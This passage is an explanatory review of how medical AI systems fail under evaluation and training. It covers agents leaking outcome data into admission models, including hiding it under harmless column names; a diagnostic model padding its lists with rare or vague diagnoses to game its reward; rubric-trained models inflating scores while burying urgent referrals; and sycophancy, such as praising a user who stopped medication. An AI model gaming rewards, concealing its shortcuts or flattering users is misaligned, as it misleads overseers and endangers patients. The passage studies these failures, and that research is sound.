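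Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in any of six runs, three with the instruction and three without it. It confirmed that the leaking columns raised the AUROC but left them out because they would not be available at admission. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its runs, but on a different version of the task. The Fable runs show that an agent can avoid the error unprompted, but they were few and went through a chat window, so they do not show how reliably it does so.

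### The same choice without a language model

Bao and colleagues found that a simpler method made the same mistake as the agents. They ran forward selection, which tries each column in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until nothing helps. It chose every leaking column in all ten runs. Forward selection compares only scores, with no information about when a column was filled in, and a column that partly records the outcome will raise the score. Switching the objective from AUROC to AUPRC changed nothing, because leaks improve both.

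Renaming the columns made no difference to forward selection either, but meaningful names may help language models avoid leakage. A small Qwen model leaked in three of five usable runs with the original names, and in all five usable runs when the names were meaningless or misleading. These are too few runs to be sure, but a model can exclude length of stay as unknown at admission only if it can identify that column.

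To find out how much of each score came from leakage, the researchers refitted the same models without the leaking columns.

| Data and system | AUPRC with leaks | AUPRC without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records, forward selection | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Chinese hospitals, agent using Qwen2.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In MIMIC-IV, leakage added 0.38 to the AUPRC but only 0.07 to the AUROC, so ranking models by AUROC would hardly have revealed it. The leakage-free scores also overstate the agents' performance, since the models they submitted could not have run at admission, when some of the information they needed was missing.

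The most reliable remedy began with a checker that traced each column to its source and rejected it if any of the source information arrived too late. The checker also rejected new columns whose source the agent had not declared, because an agent can hide length of stay in a new column with a harmless name like "risk score". An automatic rule then dropped the rejected columns and refitted the model. This removed the leaks in all ten runs without using a language model. A list of forbidden column names stopped working once someone renamed the columns.

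The checker still accepts a false declaration about where a column came from. Independent clinicians have not yet confirmed its judgements about when information becomes available, so Bao and colleagues call LeakBench a testbed rather than a validated benchmark.

No hospital used these models, so any harm to patients is inferred. The best indication of its size is net benefit, which counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If staff act on any risk above 5 per cent, each false alarm cancels out one nineteenth of a correct flag. In MIMIC-IV, the leaking model appeared to have a net benefit of 138 correct flags per 10,000 admissions, but this fell to 85 once the leaks were removed. A hospital that relied on the first figure would therefore expect warnings it would not receive.

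### Rare and vague diagnoses

A model with data leakage earns a real score, but by using the wrong information. A model learning to diagnose can also gain points by exploiting how its answers are marked. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two ways this happened in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

They trained a small language model on 959 pathology cases. Given a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, the model lists up to ten possible diseases, with the likeliest first, and asks for further tests. Once it has the results, it settles on one diagnosis. During training, a larger language model compared the list with the true diagnosis and found its position, i. For a list of n diseases, the main reward was

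e^(−i/τ) ÷ [e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)]

where τ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. With τ at 0.8, the correct disease earns 0.71 at the top of a list of five and 0.20 in second place. If it is missing, the model earns nothing. The model could also gain 0.1 for requesting tests that would distinguish between the diseases on its list.

The model learned to add rare diseases to every case because a few training cases had them. Some were impossible, such as a disease that the patient's sex ruled out. The model also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them as a match for many diseases. Neither kind of answer helps the patient, and a doctor who acted on the list might order pointless tests.

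A simpler reward gave 1 point whenever the list contained the right disease. It did not penalise padding, and the model filled an average of 9.6 of the ten places. With the researchers' preferred version of the ranked formula, the average was 7.4. But the formula barely penalises additions to a list that is already long. If the correct disease is at the top, extending the list from five diseases to ten lowers the reward only from 0.715 to 0.713.

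Hua and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.3, which also cancels the reward for a correct diagnosis. It applies when a proposed disease does not exist or clearly contradicts the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer, and when a diagnosis is too vague. To detect vagueness, the judge compares the diagnosis with the similar but wrong diseases that the original pathologists had considered. A diagnosis that fits most of them is too broad. But only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of these diseases.

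The trained model included the correct disease in its list in 64.8 per cent of 386 test cases, compared with 49.6 per cent for a model of the same size trained on worked examples. Its final diagnosis was right in 38.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.1 per cent for the other model. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to these solid gains, because the researchers did not train a version without it or report how often the two tricks occurred before and after.

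One of their own examples suggests that the trained model was still vague. An elderly woman had Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer linked to the virus HHV-8, on her eyelid. The model listed ten diseases, none of them Kaposi sarcoma. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", though a lipoma is benign. It then requested genetic tests without naming a target. The results showed HHV-8, and the model gave the right diagnosis. A real laboratory would have asked what to test for. Here, a simulator with access to the true diagnosis supplies any test results missing from the case report, so a vague request can return a very specific clue.

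### How HealthBench scores an answer

Most medical questions do not have a single correct answer that software can check. Developers therefore increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. The best known is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with criteria written by doctors for each one. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer should avoid. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

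(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (all positive points available)

HealthBench averages this score over all conversations. A rubric is more transparent than a single overall mark because anyone can see where the points came from, but its weakness is that it adds those points together.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. One criterion gives 10 points for saying that the baby needs urgent medical care. Five others give 4 points each for advice on fluids, clothing, taking a temperature, signs of dehydration and follow-up. A short answer that says only to seek urgent care, which could save the baby's life, scores 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent. A long answer that covers everything except urgent care scores 67 per cent. Even if a doctor had included a 10-point penalty for implying that the baby can stay at home, the long answer would still score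 33 per cent, the same as the short one.

### Higher scores and worse advice

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on such sums, using a collection of medical rubrics separate from HealthBench. They then tested it on HealthBench with both the ordinary score and a score based only on criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. None of these criteria appeared in training.

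| Training | Ordinary HealthBench score | Score on the doctors' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria grouped | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Criteria grouped, with one more for staying on the question | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Ordinary training raised the first score by 5.5 points, cut the second by more than half, and made answers about four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

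The researchers identified the incentive to game the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than the score changed when they rephrased an answer. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the score, because no criterion penalised it.

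The researchers recovered 38 per cent of the loss by grouping the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Much shorter answers were hardly any better, so length alone did not cause the loss. The rubrics' example answers did not cause it either, because a model trained to imitate answers written for the same collection scored 66.3 on the agreed criteria, higher than the untrained model.

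Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reported the same reversal a few months earlier and explained it differently. In their view, rubrics cover what to include far more than what to avoid. A doctor can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead. Things an answer should contain carried 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics they trained on and 76 per cent in HealthBench.

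They also distinguished flaws in the rubrics from errors in marking. When a weak language model was the judge, the medical model increasingly earned undeserved points. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The judge often gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

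But using the stronger judge did not fix the advice. Models that compared answers using the rubric chose the trained model's answer for 86 per cent of questions, while the same models without the rubric chose the untrained model's for 78 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for brevity.

Both explanations are probably right. Grouping the criteria did not fully restore the doctors' score, which it should have done if addition were the only problem. Including one missing criterion, for staying on the question, helped further. But that criterion measures much the same thing as the doctors' agreed criteria, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

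If the agreed criteria are taken as the true objective, this is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because the trained model did worse on them than the model it started from. This measure also relies on a language model's judgement, but that model is a fairly good substitute for a doctor. Its agreement with doctors' markings was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. Both experiments used small models, and no patient read the answers. The experiments show worse advice, which would cause harm only if someone acted on it or stopped reading before the urgent part.

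### Approval from users

Users also rate answers, by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing the better of two replies. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices and use its predictions as a reward. Because people like to hear that they are right, this leads to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Studies cited in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that preference models reward sycophancy.

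The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The company released the update after good results in automated tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. One Reddit user reported that the model had praised their decision to stop taking medication. The post is evidence that the model gave dangerous advice, but it doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards.

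OpenAI's account connects the behaviour to a particular reward. Most studies of medical sycophancy cannot do this because they test finished models, but they do show how easily the models give in. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that language models comply with illogical medical requests. One such request would be to write a warning against a branded painkiller that tells people to take the same drug under its generic name. In longer medical conversations, many models abandoned a correct answer within the user's first few objections.

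False evidence can have a similar effect. *The Patient Is Always Right?* describes an experiment in which researchers took evidence from clinical trials and swapped the real treatment for something else. The substitute was a nonsense word, a therapy meant for a different illness, an ordinary household item or a toxic substance. The models accepted all four, and up to 80 per cent of the answers about a toxic substance gave no sign that anything was wrong. This is better described as credulity than flattery, since the models accepted a document's claims and were not necessarily telling users what they wanted to hear.

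The timing of invented sources also seems to matter. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* reports that, in one study, such sources made models more likely to agree with a user's mistake if they came with the question, but less likely if they came after the model had answered. A patient who objects may have information the model lacks, so a model trained never to change its answer would also be dangerous. Researchers therefore distinguish between giving up a right answer and correcting a wrong one.

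Larger models may be better at resisting a user's false beliefs. One study of medical questions found that they were, but also that reasoning at length can lead a model to accept such beliefs. Earlier work on general questions had found that larger models resisted less. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

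Most of these tests use questions that researchers wrote to provoke a failure, so they cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) comes closer because it examined real conversations in which people sought health information. Some people seeking treatment recommendations asked leading questions, which invite a model to confirm what the user already believes. But researchers cannot tell from a conversation alone whether the person took the treatment or whether a doctor talked them out of it.
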